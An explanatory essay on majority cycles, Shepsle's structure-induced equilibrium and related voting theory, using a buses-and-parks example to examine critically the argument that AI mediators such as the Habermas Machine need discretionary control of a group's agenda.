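# Structure-induced equilibrium and the case for giving AI mediators control of the agenda

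## Majority cycles and the powers of an AI mediator

A structure-induced equilibrium is a group decision that stays in place because nobody whom the rules allow to propose a more popular alternative wants to do so. The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle introduced the idea in 1979 to address a problem in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how individual preferences combine into collective decisions. When a group decides several issues by majority vote and anyone may propose anything, a majority will usually prefer some alternative to whatever is chosen. Shepsle argued that real bodies settle anyway because their procedures limit who may propose what.

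Software can now take over part of that procedure. An AI mediator is an AI system that collects a group's views, drafts options or joint statements, and runs some or all of the steps to a decision. Whoever runs those steps has some agenda control, meaning power over which issues and options come to a vote, in what order, with what amendments, and when the voting stops. The coherence case is the argument, based on Shepsle's result, that a mediator needs unrestricted control of the agenda because the group's decisions would otherwise become unstable, endless or contradictory. Judging this argument requires some voting theory, and a small example covers most of it.

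### Three people, two budgets

Three participants, A, B and C, must decide how much to spend on buses and on parks. Each possible decision is a pair of numbers, in millions, with buses first, so (4,0) means 4 million for buses and nothing for parks. Each participant has an ideal point, the outcome they like best. A wants to spend nothing, so A's ideal point is (0,0). B wants to spend only on buses, at (8,0), and C wants to spend on both but more on parks, at (4,8). Each participant prefers whichever of two outcomes is closer to their ideal point, in straight-line distance on a graph of bus spending against park spending. Political scientists call these preferences Euclidean.

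The distances from each ideal point to three possible decisions are as follows.

| Participant | to (4,0) | to (3,1) | to (5,3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, at (0,0) | 4.00 | 3.16 | 5.83 |
| B, at (8,0) | 4.00 | 5.10 | 4.24 |
| C, at (4,8) | 8.00 | 7.07 | 5.10 |

Suppose that (4,0) is the status quo, the outcome that stands if no proposal passes. Someone proposes (3,1), which is nearer than (4,0) to the ideal points of A and C, so it wins two votes to one. Someone then proposes (5,3), which wins because B and C both prefer it to (3,1). But A and B both prefer (4,0) to (5,3), so a motion to return to (4,0) also passes. After three votes the group is back where it started, and nothing prevents it from repeating the cycle.

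This is a majority cycle, a set of options in which each one loses to another in a majority vote, so none is final. Every participant has a consistent ranking of the three options and votes by it throughout. The cycle arises because a different pair of participants forms the majority in each vote. The group has no Condorcet winner, meaning an option that beats every other option in pairwise majority votes.

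The win set of an option x, written W(x), is the set of all options that a majority prefers to x, so a decision is safe under open majority rule only if its win set is empty. When x is (4,0), A prefers anything inside a circle of radius 4 around (0,0), B anything inside a circle of radius 4 around (8,0), and C anything inside a circle of radius 8 around (4,8). The circles of A and B touch only at (4,0) itself, so those two can never agree on a replacement. But C's circle overlaps with each of theirs, and W(4,0) consists of these two overlaps, one leaning towards A and containing (3,1), the other leaning towards B and containing (5,1). Miller (2014) calls such regions the petals of the win set in the handbook chapter *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*.

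Cycles of the kind above need at least two issues to be decided at once. If the group decides only the bus budget, the three ideal figures are 0, 4 and 8 million, and C's figure of 4 million beats every other, because B and C vote down anything lower and A and C vote down anything higher. This is an example of the economist Duncan Black's median voter theorem, which holds for any odd number of voters, provided that each voter has one favourite point on the line and, on either side of it, likes options less the further away they are.

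### What Plott, McKelvey and Schofield proved

Three results show that the problem in the example is general. Charles Plott's, published in 1967, concerns when an unbeaten decision exists. In Miller's statement of it, for two issues, an odd number of voters and Euclidean preferences, a point is unbeaten if it is one voter's ideal point and the other voters can be paired so that the ideal points in each pair lie on opposite sides of it, on a straight line through it. For three people, this means that one ideal point must lie directly between the other two. If C's ideal point were (4,0), halfway between A and B, then (4,0) would beat every other point. If it were (4,0.1), a hundred thousand off that line, there would be no unbeaten decision. Such balance is extremely unlikely to arise by chance. McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar (1980) extended Plott's theorem to a continuous spread of voters in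 *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions*, and they also describe his conditions as highly restrictive.

Without an unbeaten option, majority preference alone does not guarantee that the voting will stay within a small region of reasonable compromises. In *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, McKelvey (1976) showed that if preferences are Euclidean and no option is unbeaten, a chain of majority votes leads from any point on the map to any other. In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, McKelvey (1979) reached virtually the same conclusion from much weaker assumptions. The participants' preferences need only be continuous, so that a tiny change in the outcome never causes a sudden jump in how much someone values it, and no two participants may have preferences that coincide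 locally.

The chain can even end at a point that everyone regrets. Start again from (4,0) and hold three votes:

- (0,3) beats (4,0), with the votes of A and C.
- (10,7) beats (0,3), with the votes of B and C.
- (12,1) beats (10,7), with the votes of A and B.

The group now spends 12 million on buses and 1 million on parks. The distance between the budget and each person's ideal point has grown from 4 to 12.0 for A, from 4 to 4.1 for B, and from 8 to 10.6 for C. All three are worse off than when they began, although a majority approved every step. Economists say that (4,0) Pareto-dominates (12,1), which means that at least one person prefers (4,0) and nobody prefers (12,1).

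Norman Schofield's 1978 theorem often shares a name with McKelvey's, but it concerns a different sort of path. The chain to (12,1) makes long jumps across the map, whereas Schofield asked what happens when the group moves continuously, through very small changes that each have majority support. Miller explains that, with two issues, a majority's support for moving in a given direction runs out before the path can jump to the far side, so the path stays essentially within the set of outcomes that no other outcome Pareto-dominates. For A, B and C, that set is the triangle between their ideal points. Small changes can still move the group around inside the triangle, but they cannot take it out to (12,1).

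Writers on voting call these the chaos theorems, a name that has caused some confusion, because McKelvey proved that a path exists without predicting that any group would follow it. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, list the conditions under which one person could steer a group along such a path. That person must know everyone's preferences and be free to make as many proposals as the path requires, however different from one another. The voters must be myopic, comparing only the two options in front of them rather than foreseeing, as sophisticated voters would, where each result leads. They must also act on very small differences. In the last of the three votes above, A has to vote for a package at a distance of 12.04 because the alternative is at 12.21, even though both are very bad for A. A real participant might well abstain or question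 how the group reached that choice.

The example also makes chaos easy, because the three ideal points are far from Plott's balance. Miller measures that imbalance by the yolk, the smallest circle that touches every median line. A median line has no more than half of the ideal points on either side. A single vote can increase the group's distance from the yolk's centre by at most twice the yolk's radius. Here the radius is about 2.5 million, and three votes are enough to take the group far from the centre. In a group with a small yolk, moving that far takes many votes, and the outcomes must swing wildly back and forth across the map. Feld and colleagues therefore expect plausible procedures to produce outcomes near the centre, even when someone is trying to steer them elsewhere.

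Political scientists have disagreed about how much to infer from majority cycles. In *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics*, Fiorina and Shepsle (1980) accepted that majority rule is "almost always in disequilibrium" when nothing artificially restrains preferences, and reported that some of their colleagues took the slogan "anything can happen" to rule out a science of politics. Others were less alarmed. Actual legislatures look fairly predictable, and Shepsle's structure-induced equilibrium was meant to explain this anomaly. The safest reading for the coherence case is the literal one, that with several issues and no limits on proposals, majority preference alone does not determine a stopping place, so something else has to.

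### What an AI mediator does

The best-documented AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind built and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it with several thousand people in the United Kingdom, typically in groups of five. Each group spent about an hour on three questions, roughly fifteen minutes on each. A typical question was "Should we lower the voting age to 16?"

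A round begins with each participant spending five minutes privately writing a paragraph that gives an opinion and usually some reasons. The participants do not argue with one another. A system of large language models uses their paragraphs to draft group statements meant to win the widest possible endorsement. It predicts how each participant would rank the drafts and uses the predictions to select several to show them. The participants rate and rank these statements, and a ranked-choice count picks a winner. Each participant then privately writes a critique of the winner. The system uses the critiques, the original opinions and the first winner to write a set of revised statements, which the participants rank in the same way. Finally, they vote between the winners of the two rankings.

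The system produces a paragraph that a group can endorse, not a budget, and nothing in the experiments bound anyone to act on it. Tessler and colleagues describe the common ground it expresses as shared information that later proposals can draw on. Applying voting theory to the system therefore requires imagining the same protocol with A, B and C in the group and drafts that read "spend 3 million on buses and 1 million on parks". This is a small change, because a statement on a contested policy usually takes a position on several matters, each of which is an issue in the sense of the theorems.

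### Five powers over the agenda

Agenda control consists of several powers that different actors may hold. Five matter for a mediator: defining the issues, drafting the options, ordering the votes, admitting amendments and closing the process. The buses-and-parks example shows that each is worth having.

Whoever sets the order of votes chooses the outcome. If (4,0), (3,1) and (5,3) meet in a knockout, where two options face each other and the survivor faces the third, the option that enters last always wins because it beats the survivor of the first vote. Power over closing works in much the same way. If the group starts from (4,0) and makes its proposals in the sequence described above, the decision is (3,1) if voting stops after one vote, (5,3) after two, and (4,0) again after three. Power over drafting is as strong, since A and C get their way if (3,1) is the only alternative that ever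 reaches the group, and B and C do if it is (5,1).

The table sets out what each power amounts to in the example, and who held it in the Habermas Machine experiments.

| Power | In the buses-and-parks decision | In the experiments of Tessler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the issues | Whether buses and parks form one question or two, and whether a third item joins them | The designers |
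| Drafting options | Which packages the group ever sees | The model |
| Ordering votes | Whether (5,3) enters before or after (3,1) | The designers, through the protocol |
| Admitting amendments | Whether B may answer (3,1) with (5,3) | Divided: the designers fixed when participants could object, and the model settled what became of the objections |
| Closing the process | Whether the group stops at (3,1) or goes on voting | The designers, through the protocol |

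A language model wrote the first list of discussion questions from examples before any group met. The designers then vetted the list to remove questions likely to provoke offensive comments, which left about 5,500. For a later experiment, a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people whose make-up matched the UK population, Tessler and colleagues gave every group the same nine questions, on subjects such as immigration, the retirement age and climate change. They picked subjects that earlier participants had rated as highly important. In both cases, neither the mediator nor the participants could change the question once a discussion was under way.

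The order of votes was equally rigid. Participants ranked all the drafts of a round together, so no draft gained from entering late, and the single head-to-head contest came at the end, always between the same two winners. The experiments allowed one round of critiques before closing. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the system's designers, notes that the cycle of critique and revision could run longer, until a preset stopping point. It also leaves gathering opinions and managing a live conversation, for instance by sharing out speaking time, to other systems or human moderators.

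Amendments are a less clear case. Every participant could object to the winning statement, and the system could not refuse to receive an objection, but no participant could put an alternative wording on the ballot. For example, B could complain that (3,1) leaves too little for buses and hope that a revised draft would reflect that, but could not make the group vote on (5,3). The model determined how much of each critique went into the revised drafts, and in what words.

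That leaves the model with all of the drafting and much of the amending, and it does both by something close to judgement. Tessler and colleagues say in the later paper that language models do not follow prescribed, deterministic rules when they generate text. In their view, this lets the models handle a wide range of opinions, but it can also weaken the legitimacy of the result because participants cannot check the reasoning against a known procedure. The powers that the designers kept are not neutral either, because someone had to decide that agreement was the goal and that two rounds were enough. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, examines the norms and values embedded in the Habermas Machine's design and their implications for deliberative democracy.

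Other builders could divide the powers differently. In *Agora*, a paper on software for practising the search for consensus, Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) cite a study by McKinney that identifies eleven possible uses of AI in citizens' assemblies, from helping to set the agenda to writing consensus statements. A mediator could be allowed to suggest which issues to take up, decide which objections deserve a fresh round, and end the discussion when it judges that further talk would be wasted. It would then hold all five powers, like a chairperson who makes up the procedure on the spot.

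### The coherence case in four steps

The coherence case concerns whether a mediator should have that much latitude. Its key term is discretion, which means controlling the agenda by case-by-case judgement rather than by a rule fixed in advance. A package is a combination of decisions on several issues, which a group may adopt together or piece by piece. This version of the case is a reconstruction from voting theory and the way AI mediators work, not any particular author's stated position.

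1. When a group decides several issues by majority vote and anyone may propose anything, each outcome can lose to another, and the voting can go round without end.
2. Structure, in the sense of limits on which proposals people may make and who may make them, stops the cycling.
3. A mediator's agenda control is structure of this kind.
4. Therefore, limiting the mediator's discretion brings the cycling back, and with it unstable decisions, endless revision or contradictory packages.

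The argument is intuitively appealing. Premise 1 rests on theorems, though they establish what can happen, not how often it does. Premise 2 summarizes Shepsle's idea. A mediator that works in prose also seems to need structure more than a parliament does, because a participant's critique can raise a new issue. C might object that a draft on buses and parks ignores cyclists, which would turn a decision with two issues into one with three. A defender of the coherence case would add that no rulebook can foresee every new issue, and that someone has to decide whether cyclists belong in the discussion when the objection is raised.

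Premise 3 is about agenda control, but the conclusion is about discretion. One mediator for A, B and C could always follow a published procedure of three drafts, one round of critiques, a ranking and a final vote. Another could decide as it goes along whose objection to turn into a new draft, whether to reopen the parks budget, and when the group has talked enough. Both restrict what can come to a vote, so both supply structure in the sense of premise 2, but only the second has this discretion. The coherence case therefore has to show that the group would start cycling again if it replaced the second mediator with the first. Testing this step from structure to discretion starts with how limits on proposals produce stability.

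## How limits on proposals produce stable outcomes

In 1981 the economist Gordon Tullock asked why legislatures are so stable if majority rule is as unstable as the theorems suggest. He observed that in the real world "acts are passed with reasonable dispatch and then remain unchanged for very long periods" (quoted in LegBranch's *Things Institutionalists Know that You Should*, 2011), which seemed to him to conflict sharply with the theory. Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast replied with their general account of how limits on proposals produce stability.

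Tullock's own answer was vote trading, or logrolling. Members trade their votes on matters they care little about for votes on matters they care about more. In the buses-and-parks example, suppose the status quo is (4,0). A wants a smaller bus budget and C wants some money for parks, but neither has a majority. C could promise to vote for cutting the bus budget to 3 million if A promises to vote for spending 1 million on parks. The trade produces (3,1), which both prefer to (4,0).

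Shepsle and Weingast thought vote trading was a misleading explanation for stable outcomes, partly because someone can always make a better offer. B can tempt C away with (5,3), and A can then offer B a return to (4,0), so trading follows the same cycle as voting. Shepsle and Weingast were more concerned with enforcement. If the group votes on buses first, C keeps the bargain and the bus budget falls to 3 million. A now has what A wanted and does best by voting against the parks. B votes against them too, and the group ends up at (3,0), which is slightly worse for C than the original budget. In a market, C could sue for breach of contract, but a legislature has no court for promises between its members, and a reputation for keeping one's word is an imperfect substitute.

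A legislature could set up such a court, but Shepsle and Weingast expected a binding rule to take less effort. Members would have to negotiate new contracts covering many contingencies for every decision, whereas they would have to agree on a rule only once. Shepsle and Weingast concluded that legislatures owe their stability to restrictions on this kind of exchange rather than to the exchange itself.

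### Who may propose what

Shepsle (1979), in *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models*, had already described restrictions of this sort. He complained that social choice theory had studied how votes add up while saying very little about the organizations in which people cast them. Shepsle therefore put three features of organization into his model:

- A committee system divides the members into smaller groups that prepare proposals.
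- A jurisdictional arrangement divides the issues among the committees, so that one might handle buses and another parks.
- An amendment control rule determines what the full body may do to a committee's proposal. Under a closed rule, members can only accept or reject it. Under a germaneness rule, they may amend it, but only on the issue that the proposal concerns.

The vocabulary comes from Congress, but Shepsle intended the concepts for organizations of many kinds. In 1981 he and Weingast folded all such rules into one definition. Let x be the status quo, and let s be any coalition, meaning one or more participants who act together. The definition uses three sets of options:

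- g_s(x) contains every option that the rules allow s to propose when x is the status quo.
- P_s(x) contains the options in g_s(x) that s prefers to x and therefore wants to propose.
- W(x) is the win set of x, as before.

An outcome x* is a structure-induced equilibrium if W(x*) ∩ P_s(x*) = ∅ for every coalition s. This means that if a proposal would pass, either no one is allowed to make it or no one who is allowed to make it wants to.

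Open majority rule is the special case in which every coalition may propose anything. If y is any option in W(x), the majority that prefers y to x is a coalition that can propose y and wants to, so y lies in both sets and x is not an equilibrium. Without limits on proposals, x can therefore be an equilibrium only if its win set is empty, which is Plott's rare case. Each limit removes options from some g_s(x) and so from P_s(x). As long as people vote as before, removing proposals can add equilibria but cannot remove any.

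Limits on proposals leave the win set unchanged. At a structure-induced equilibrium, a majority nearly always prefers some other outcome, and its members may know this, but the limits give them no way to bring that outcome to a vote.

### One issue at a time

The simplest useful limit is issue-by-issue voting, under which each proposal may change only one issue. Anyone may propose any budget for buses or any budget for parks, but may not change both in the same proposal. Suppose again that the status quo is (4,0), at distances of 4, 4 and 8 from the ideal points of A, B and C. A motion can raise or cut spending on buses, but it can only raise spending on parks, which is already zero. The table shows the new distances after a change of 1 million in each possible direction, and the resulting votes.

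| Proposal | A | B | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5,0), more for buses | 5.00, against | 3.00, for | 8.06, against | Fails, 1 to 2 |
| (3,0), less for buses | 3.00, for | 5.00, against | 8.06, against | Fails, 1 to 2 |
| (4,1), more for parks | 4.12, against | 4.12, against | 7.00, for | Fails, 1 to 2 |

Larger changes also fail. Any increase in the bus budget moves the outcome further from what A and C want, so both oppose it. Two of the three members likewise oppose any cut in buses and any spending on parks. If a change is large enough, the third member opposes it as well.

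A and C would still win a vote on (3,1), but that motion is out of order because it changes two budgets. They also can't get there in two steps, because the first step would be either (3,0) or (4,1), and both fail. On the graph, the two petals of the win set are as large as they were under open majority rule, but they lie in the spaces between the horizontal and vertical lines through (4,0), and the permitted motions all lie on those lines.

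Black's median voter theorem, applied to each issue separately, explains why the group settles at this particular point. The median bus budget is 4 million, as before. The ideal parks budgets are 0, 0 and 8 million, so the median is 0 and C, who wanted 8 million, gets nothing for parks. In Shepsle's model, the outcome combines the median on each issue. It need not be a typical participant's favourite, and in this example it is nobody's ideal point.

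An equilibrium that holds a group in place might still be hard to reach. Fiorina and Shepsle call holding a group retention and drawing one in attraction, and they give an example of retention without attraction. Four voters choose among five options, and a motion needs three votes. Four of the options form a cycle. The fifth ties two to two with each of the others, so any motion to adopt it or replace it fails, and the group will choose it only if that is where the group starts.

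Issue-by-issue voting does better in the buses-and-parks example. Suppose the group has ended up at (12,1), the budget that left everyone worse off. A motion to cut buses to 4 million passes with the votes of A and C, while B is indifferent. A motion to spend nothing on parks then passes with the votes of A and B. These two votes bring the group back to (4,0), and it would reach the same budget if it voted on parks first.

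The order makes no difference because the preferences are separable, meaning that the bus budget each person wants does not depend on the parks budget. Real preferences are often linked. For example, someone may want fewer buses if there is a park within walking distance. The group then needs a pair of budgets in which each is the median preference given the other. Suppose the median participant wants 5 − p/2 million for buses when parks get p million, and the median participant wants 4 − b/2 million for parks when buses get b million. Both conditions hold when buses get 4 million and parks get 2 million, since 5 − 2/2 = 4 and 4 − 4/2 = 2.

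Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a pair exists if the range of budgets is bounded and the medians change smoothly. Replacing each figure in a budget with the median that participants would want given the other figure turns every possible budget into a possible budget. By the theorem, this replacement leaves at least one budget unchanged, and such a budget is an equilibrium. The argument works for any number of issues. The existence of such equilibria for institutions more generally took longer to establish. In *Shepsle and Weingast Corpus, Including Three Unpublished Papers from 1980-1981*, Weingast recalls that it was still in doubt when he and Shepsle wrote a long paper on it, half of which they never published, but he considers the doubt resolved.

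### All the projects or none

Some decisions do not divide well into issues because the disagreement is entirely about who gets what. Suppose A, B and C each want a project in their own neighbourhood. Each project costs 3 million, split equally among the three, and is worth 4 million to the person who wants it and nothing to the others. The table shows each person's net gain in millions.

| Package | A | B | C |
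|---|---|---|---|
| No projects | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All three projects | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A's and B's projects | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| A's project only | 3 | −1 | −1 |

Under open majority rule, the group cannot settle on a set of projects. Everyone prefers all three projects to none, but A and B can do better by dropping C's project. A and C then prefer A's project alone to that pair because the bill is smaller. B and C would rather have no projects than A's alone, which puts the group back where it began.

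A take-it-or-leave-it rule ends this. The participants vote once, choosing between no projects and a package with one project from each of them, and they can't amend the package. All three vote for it. A and B would still like to drop C's project, so the win set of the full package contains their two-project plan, as well as the corresponding plans for the other pairs, but the rule doesn't let any pair propose its plan. Unlike issue-by-issue voting, which bars packages, this rule allows a vote only on a package.

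A clerk could run either procedure, because neither gives anyone discretion over the agenda. Under issue-by-issue voting, the clerk counts how many budgets a motion changes. Under the package rule, the clerk collects one project per person and calls a vote. Someone chose the rules beforehand, and other rules would have given other results, but nobody judges whose proposal deserves a hearing while the group is deciding. This matters for the coherence case because its second premise, that structure stops cycling, is true in both examples, even though no one in them has the kind of power that the conclusion says a mediator needs.

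Giving someone discretion over the agenda can also produce a structure-induced equilibrium. This happens when only a single convenor may make proposals, and under some milder arrangements. Fain, in *The Existence of Institutional Equilibria and the Possibility of Manipulation*, studied committees whose chairman may require the final outcome to lie on a line of the chairman's choosing, provided that the line passes through the status quo. He showed that structure-induced equilibria always exist under this form of agenda control, in various institutional settings. The chairman's choice of line can still overturn a settled decision. For example, (4,0) is stable under a fixed rule of one issue at a time, but a chairman who sides with A or C could choose the diagonal that runs through (4,0) and (3,1). The median along that diagonal is (2,2), which beats (4,0) with the votes of A and C.

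### What can remove the equilibrium

Shepsle's result rests on assumptions about the rules and about the voters, and later writers have tested both. Douglas Dion examined its robustness in 1992 and found that weakening almost any of the assumptions can remove the equilibrium. The buses-and-parks example gives some sense of how little it takes. Suppose that the group keeps issue-by-issue voting but makes a sensible-sounding exception for modest compromises, so that a motion may change both budgets if it changes neither by more than 1 million. Three votes follow:

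- (3,1) beats (4,0), with the votes of A and C, under the exception.
- (4,1) beats (3,1), with the votes of B and C, as an ordinary motion on buses.
- (4,0) beats (4,1), with the votes of A and B, as an ordinary motion on parks.

One narrow exception has created a cycle, even though the original rule still governs two of the three votes. A cycle would also arise if the group merged buses and parks into one jurisdiction, because a single motion could then cover both.

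This is probably the best support for the coherence case in the literature on Shepsle. If small changes in the rules can bring cycling back, a group shouldn't assume that any published procedure will prevent it. But Dion's finding concerns what can happen when an assumption fails, not how often that happens. The finding also applies to discretion as much as to rules. A mediator who used case-by-case judgement to admit modest compromises would let in the motion that starts the cycle above. Keeping (4,0) in place requires blocking (3,1) every time, which a rule can do at least as reliably as a person.

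Voters' expectations also cause problems. In 1981, Arthur Denzau and Robert Mackay examined issue-by-issue voting, assuming that voters correctly foresee how one decision will affect the next. With separable preferences, this foresight changes nothing in the example. Everyone can see that the parks budget will be zero whatever happens to buses, so sophisticated and myopic voters compare the same bus budgets, and the median is still 4 million.

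When one decision affects the next, people who look ahead may treat a vote on a single issue as a vote on a package, even if the rules separate the issues. Suppose a separate parks department sets the parks budget after seeing the bus budget, and everyone knows it will spend 1 million if the bus budget is 3 million, nothing if it is 4 million, and 3 million if it is 5 million. A sophisticated voter choosing among bus budgets of 3, 4 and 5 is then choosing among the packages (3,1), (4,0) and (5,3). These are the three packages in the original cycle, so the bus vote cycles too, with 3 beating 4, 5 beating 3, and 4 beating 5. Linked preferences can have the same effect without a separate department, because the parks budget people will want later depends on the bus budget they approve now.

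Foresight can also make an outcome more stable than anyone would like. Suppose the example has committees, so that only B may propose changes to the bus budget and only C may propose changes to the parks budget. The group starts from (6,5) under a closed rule. A and C would vote to cut buses, but B, who wants 8 million for buses, will not propose a cut. A and B would vote to cut parks, but C will not propose that. B and C would each like to raise the budget they control, but either proposal would lose. So no proposal that could pass comes to a vote. The same reasoning holds for every budget with between 4 and 8 million for buses and between zero and 8 million for parks, so all of these budgets are structure-induced equilibria, and the group keeps whichever one it already has.

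If a germaneness rule replaces the closed rule and the status quo is (4,10), the group can get stuck with a budget that everybody wants to change. All three participants think 10 million is too much for parks and prefer (4,8). If C is myopic, C proposes (4,8), and A and B then amend the parks budget to zero. If C is sophisticated, C foresees this amendment and proposes nothing, because C's ideal point is 2 away from (4,10) but 8 away from (4,0). Under a closed rule, C could safely have proposed (4,8), which would have passed unanimously.

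Krehbiel, in *Sophisticated Committees and Structure-Induced Equilibria in Congress*, extended Shepsle's theory to committees that take account of what the other members want. He accepted that the original theory was a simplification but argued that it was still useful, because the revised version also explained how committees could stabilize what Congress does. *Sophistication, Myopia, and the Theory of Legislatures* (2017) provides evidence that people in these positions do look ahead. It reports experiments in which a committee acted first and a larger legislature second. Predictions that assumed sophisticated behaviour were more accurate than those that assumed myopia, under both open and closed rules, and whether or not the members had similar preferences. A designer who assumes that participants will vote on each question as if it were the last could therefore be wrong about what outcome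 a procedure will produce, and about whether that outcome will be stable.

### Riker's objection

So far, the rules have been treated as fixed. William Riker doubted that this was justified. In *Implications from the Disequilibrium of Majority Rule for the Study of Institutions* (1980), he described institutions as "congealed tastes" and "unstable constants". If rules determine outcomes, people who disagree about outcomes will also disagree about rules, and the argument that majority preferences over budgets cycle also applies to majority preferences over rules. Cox and McCubbins, in *Bonding, Structure and the Stability of Political Parties*, call this the most important criticism of Shepsle's approach.

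Suppose the group is stuck at (12,1) and chooses between three rulebooks before it votes on a new budget. Everyone can work out which budget each rulebook would lead to.

| Rulebook | Outcome, starting from (12,1) |
|---|---|
| Issue-by-issue voting | (4,0) |
| One yes-or-no vote on (3,1) | (3,1), with the votes of A and C |
| One yes-or-no vote on (5,3) | (5,3), with the votes of A and C |

Each rulebook produces a stable outcome once the group has adopted it, but majority preferences now cycle over the rulebooks instead of the outcomes. A and C prefer a vote on (3,1) to issue-by-issue voting, B and C prefer a vote on (5,3) to a vote on (3,1), and A and B prefer issue-by-issue voting to a vote on (5,3).

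Brian Humes showed formally in 1993 that the choice of a germaneness rule, which defines what counts as a single issue, is subject to the same instability as the decision the rule was supposed to settle. Any one such rule limits the possible outcomes, but different ways of dividing a decision into issues produce different medians, so choosing between rules is indirectly choosing between outcomes.

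Shepsle and Weingast saw this difficulty and gave several reasons to think it less serious than it looks. One is that groups seldom choose their rules by simple majority. In Congress, for instance, suspending the rules takes a special majority. Shepsle and Weingast noted that if a bare majority could suspend them, this would be no different from open majority rule. In a group of three, anything more than a simple majority means unanimity. If A, B and C start with issue-by-issue voting and need unanimity to change it, B blocks the vote on (3,1), and A and B both oppose the vote on (5,3).

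The reply works, but a special majority protects whichever rules the group starts with. If the group had started with the yes-or-no vote on (5,3), C would have blocked a change to issue-by-issue voting. Legislatures also don't always require a special majority. In the House of Representatives, a simple majority can adopt a special rule that sets the terms of amendment for a single bill, usually after the committee has delivered the bill.

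Another reply is that trying to change an institution's rules is risky, because the people in control may punish those who try and fail. In McKelvey's model, making a proposal carries no penalty, so somebody will always make one that can win. Moving from (4,0) to (3,1) brings A and C less than 1 million closer to their ideal points, and they will not try to change the rules to get there if the punishment could outweigh that gain. Rule changes could still happen, but they should be less frequent.

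A group that is writing its rules also tends to have a definite fallback. The United States Constitutional Convention had the Articles of Confederation. The Articles would stand if the delegates failed, so whatever they wrote had to be able to beat the Articles. In effect, they voted on the status quo last, whether or not a formal rule required it. A fallback like this rules out some outcomes but doesn't always leave only one. In the example, the fallback is (12,1), and all three rulebooks lead to an outcome that beats it.

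Shepsle returned to the problem in a 1986 essay that distinguished institutional equilibria from equilibrium institutions. An institutional equilibrium is an outcome that is stable under a given set of rules. An equilibrium institution is a set of rules that is itself stable, because those who could change it choose not to. They may leave the rules alone because changing them takes time and effort, or because they cannot tell what other rules would bring. The second reason doesn't apply in the example, where everyone can calculate all three outcomes. It matters more when the rules will govern a hundred decisions that nobody can foresee, since A may not know which rule will favour A in most of them.

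Together, the replies explain why rules can last but don't show that they must. Fiorina and Shepsle conceded that an undesirable equilibrium gives the losers a reason to upset it. Losers can change the rules, invent new options, remove old ones, change how people think about the choice, take the decision to another body, or leave. In the draft paper *Rules and Rule Breaking, Institutions and Institutional Change*, Shepsle later asked whether rules that people break, reinterpret and revise are "too wobbly a foundation" for studying institutions. Cox and McCubbins attributed the stability of a legislature's rules to organizations outside it, such as political parties.

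### When an outside operator sets the rules

In AI mediation, the rules can also come from outside the group, set by the operator who sets up the mediator and decides how it will run. An operator who fixes the question, the instructions to the model and the number of rounds before the participants arrive avoids Riker's objection, because A, B and C can't cycle over rulebooks if no one asks them to choose one. Most replies to Riker try to explain why legislators, who choose their own rules, leave those rules alone. That explanation isn't needed when the participants can't change the rules. In the Habermas Machine experiments, for example, no group could vote to change its question or add a round.

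In exchange, the participants give up control over the rules. A and C may both prefer the yes-or-no vote on (3,1), but they have no way to get it even though they form a majority. The participants still disagree over the rules, and the operator has settled the matter for them, perhaps without noticing. An operator who can work out that one protocol leads to (4,0) and another to (5,3) chooses a budget by choosing a protocol. The tastes that congeal into the institution, to borrow Riker's phrase, are then the operator's. This holds even if the mediator has no discretion, so a published procedure protects participants from a mediator who improvises during the discussion but not from a slanted procedure.

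An operator could give back some of that control and keep most of the stability. One way is to let participants change the protocol only between decisions and only by a large majority, which applies the first of Shepsle and Weingast's replies. Another is to settle the protocol before anyone knows which questions it will govern, which makes it harder to choose a rule for the sake of a particular result. The remaining escape routes on Fiorina and Shepsle's list are harder to close. C can refuse to take part or ask the city council to ignore the result, and a mediator whose conclusions bind nobody can do little about either.

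Fixing the instructions in advance also constrains the model less than it appears to if following them requires judgement. "Reject any draft that changes more than one budget" is a rule of Shepsle's kind, and anyone can check whether the model followed it. The operator could publish "Revise the draft in the light of reasonable objections" and never change a word of it, but the model would still have to decide whether each objection is reasonable, so it would have discretion over amendments.

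## How often open majority rule is unstable in practice

The first premise of the coherence case is that open majority voting on several issues can cycle endlessly. Fiorina and Shepsle wrote that the theorems behind this premise show that majority cycles are "both generic and pervasive". But the theorems only describe what majorities prefer. The coherence case also assumes that a dissatisfied majority will notice that it prefers an alternative, propose it and keep the voting going. A group might still choose something sensible quickly and stop there, even if every option would lose to some other in a majority vote.

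### Committees in the laboratory

In the classic test, *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule* (1978), Fiorina and Plott asked groups of five to choose a point on a blackboard and paid each member more the closer the choice was to that member's assigned ideal point. Anyone could propose a new point, and any proposal that won a majority became the status quo. Voting ended when a majority agreed to adjourn. When a group's ideal points met Plott's conditions, an unbeaten option existed, and the group finished at or near it. Groups without an unbeaten option finished surprisingly close to the same place. Fiorina and Plott concluded that these outcomes were more predictable than some of the theory suggested.

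Forty years later, Dougherty, Kisaalita and colleagues (2018), in *Stopping rules for majority voting*, repeated the test with 49 groups of five at the University of Georgia. A computer picked a proposer at random in each round, and the members could not talk. The experiment used two sets of ideal points, which differed only in one member's position. In the first set, that member's ideal point was (39,68), which no other option could beat. In the second, it was (51,59), and every option could lose to some other. Some groups voted on when to adjourn, and others had a fixed 15 minutes.

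| Average result | With an unbeaten option | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Final distance from (39,68), vote to adjourn | 7.7 | 16.1 |
| Final distance from (39,68), 15 minutes | about 23 | 11.2 |
| Rounds of voting, vote to adjourn | 7.8 | 11.1 |
| Rounds of voting, 15 minutes | 11.7 | 12.8 |

All the groups started at (190,140), about 167 units from (39,68), so even those without an unbeaten option covered roughly nine-tenths of that distance. Some of the increase from 7.7 to 16.1 may only reflect the 15-unit move in one member's ideal point. The average of 23 is due to one group that never left the starting point, and without that group it is below 5.

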